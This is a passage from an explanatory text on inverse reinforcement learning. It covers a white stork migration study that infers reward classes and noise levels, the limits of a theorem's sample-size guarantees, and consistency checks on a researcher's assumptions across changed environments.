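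In simulations on a grid with 80 cells, Zhu and colleagues generated 300 trajectories of 1,000 steps each and used a standard statistical criterion to choose K and H. Both choices were correct in 90 to 100% of runs, depending on the true values. They then applied the method to the autumn migration of 79 white storks, using 140 yearly tracks with 10,343 daily movements on a map of 7,893 cells. The criterion favoured four rewards and three noise levels. Younger birds were more likely to belong to a class that flies south-west. Older birds were more likely to belong to a class that stays in the north, and each additional year of age was associated with a 10.8 percentage point increase in that probability.

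The theorem gives these four classes little support. With K = 4 and H = 3, its sufficient length is 189,431 steps, while the average track has about 74. The theorem also requires every combination to occur, but three of the twelve had practically no birds. Four rewards scored barely better than three on the criterion. The evidence for more than one noise level is much stronger, because models with a single noise level fitted far worse for every number of rewards tested. The age pattern is also plausible because older storks compete better for food and have less need to leave.

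### When rewards change with the setting

Combining observations from several settings works only if the same rewards drive behaviour in all of them. People may want different things at work and at home, and an agent may come to dislike a button that no longer does anything. A new environment that differs more from the old one can narrow the set of fitting distributions further, but it also makes it harder to believe that nothing else has changed. Zhu and colleagues make a similar assumption, that a stork keeps the same reward and noise level for a whole season.

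The results also depend on the behaviour model. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that its guarantees still hold if the expert isn't quite soft-optimal or if the researcher has the noise level wrong. In either case there is an additional error, proportional to how far the expert falls short of the assumed optimum, which more data won't remove.

Observing the agent in several settings at least allows some checks on the researcher's assumptions. Suppose the agent in the two-state example follows the uniform policy while the switch works, and presses the broken switch 99.99% of the time. This implies D = 10, and an agent with D = 10 would now switch 99.97% of the time in state 2. If it still switches there only half the time, no single reward fits both policies. Its rewards may have changed, it may not know that the switch is broken, or it may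 not be soft-optimal. The researcher can't tell which, but she knows that at least one of her assumptions is wrong.

Passing such a check doesn't prove the assumptions right, since Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner and reward would pass it in every environment.
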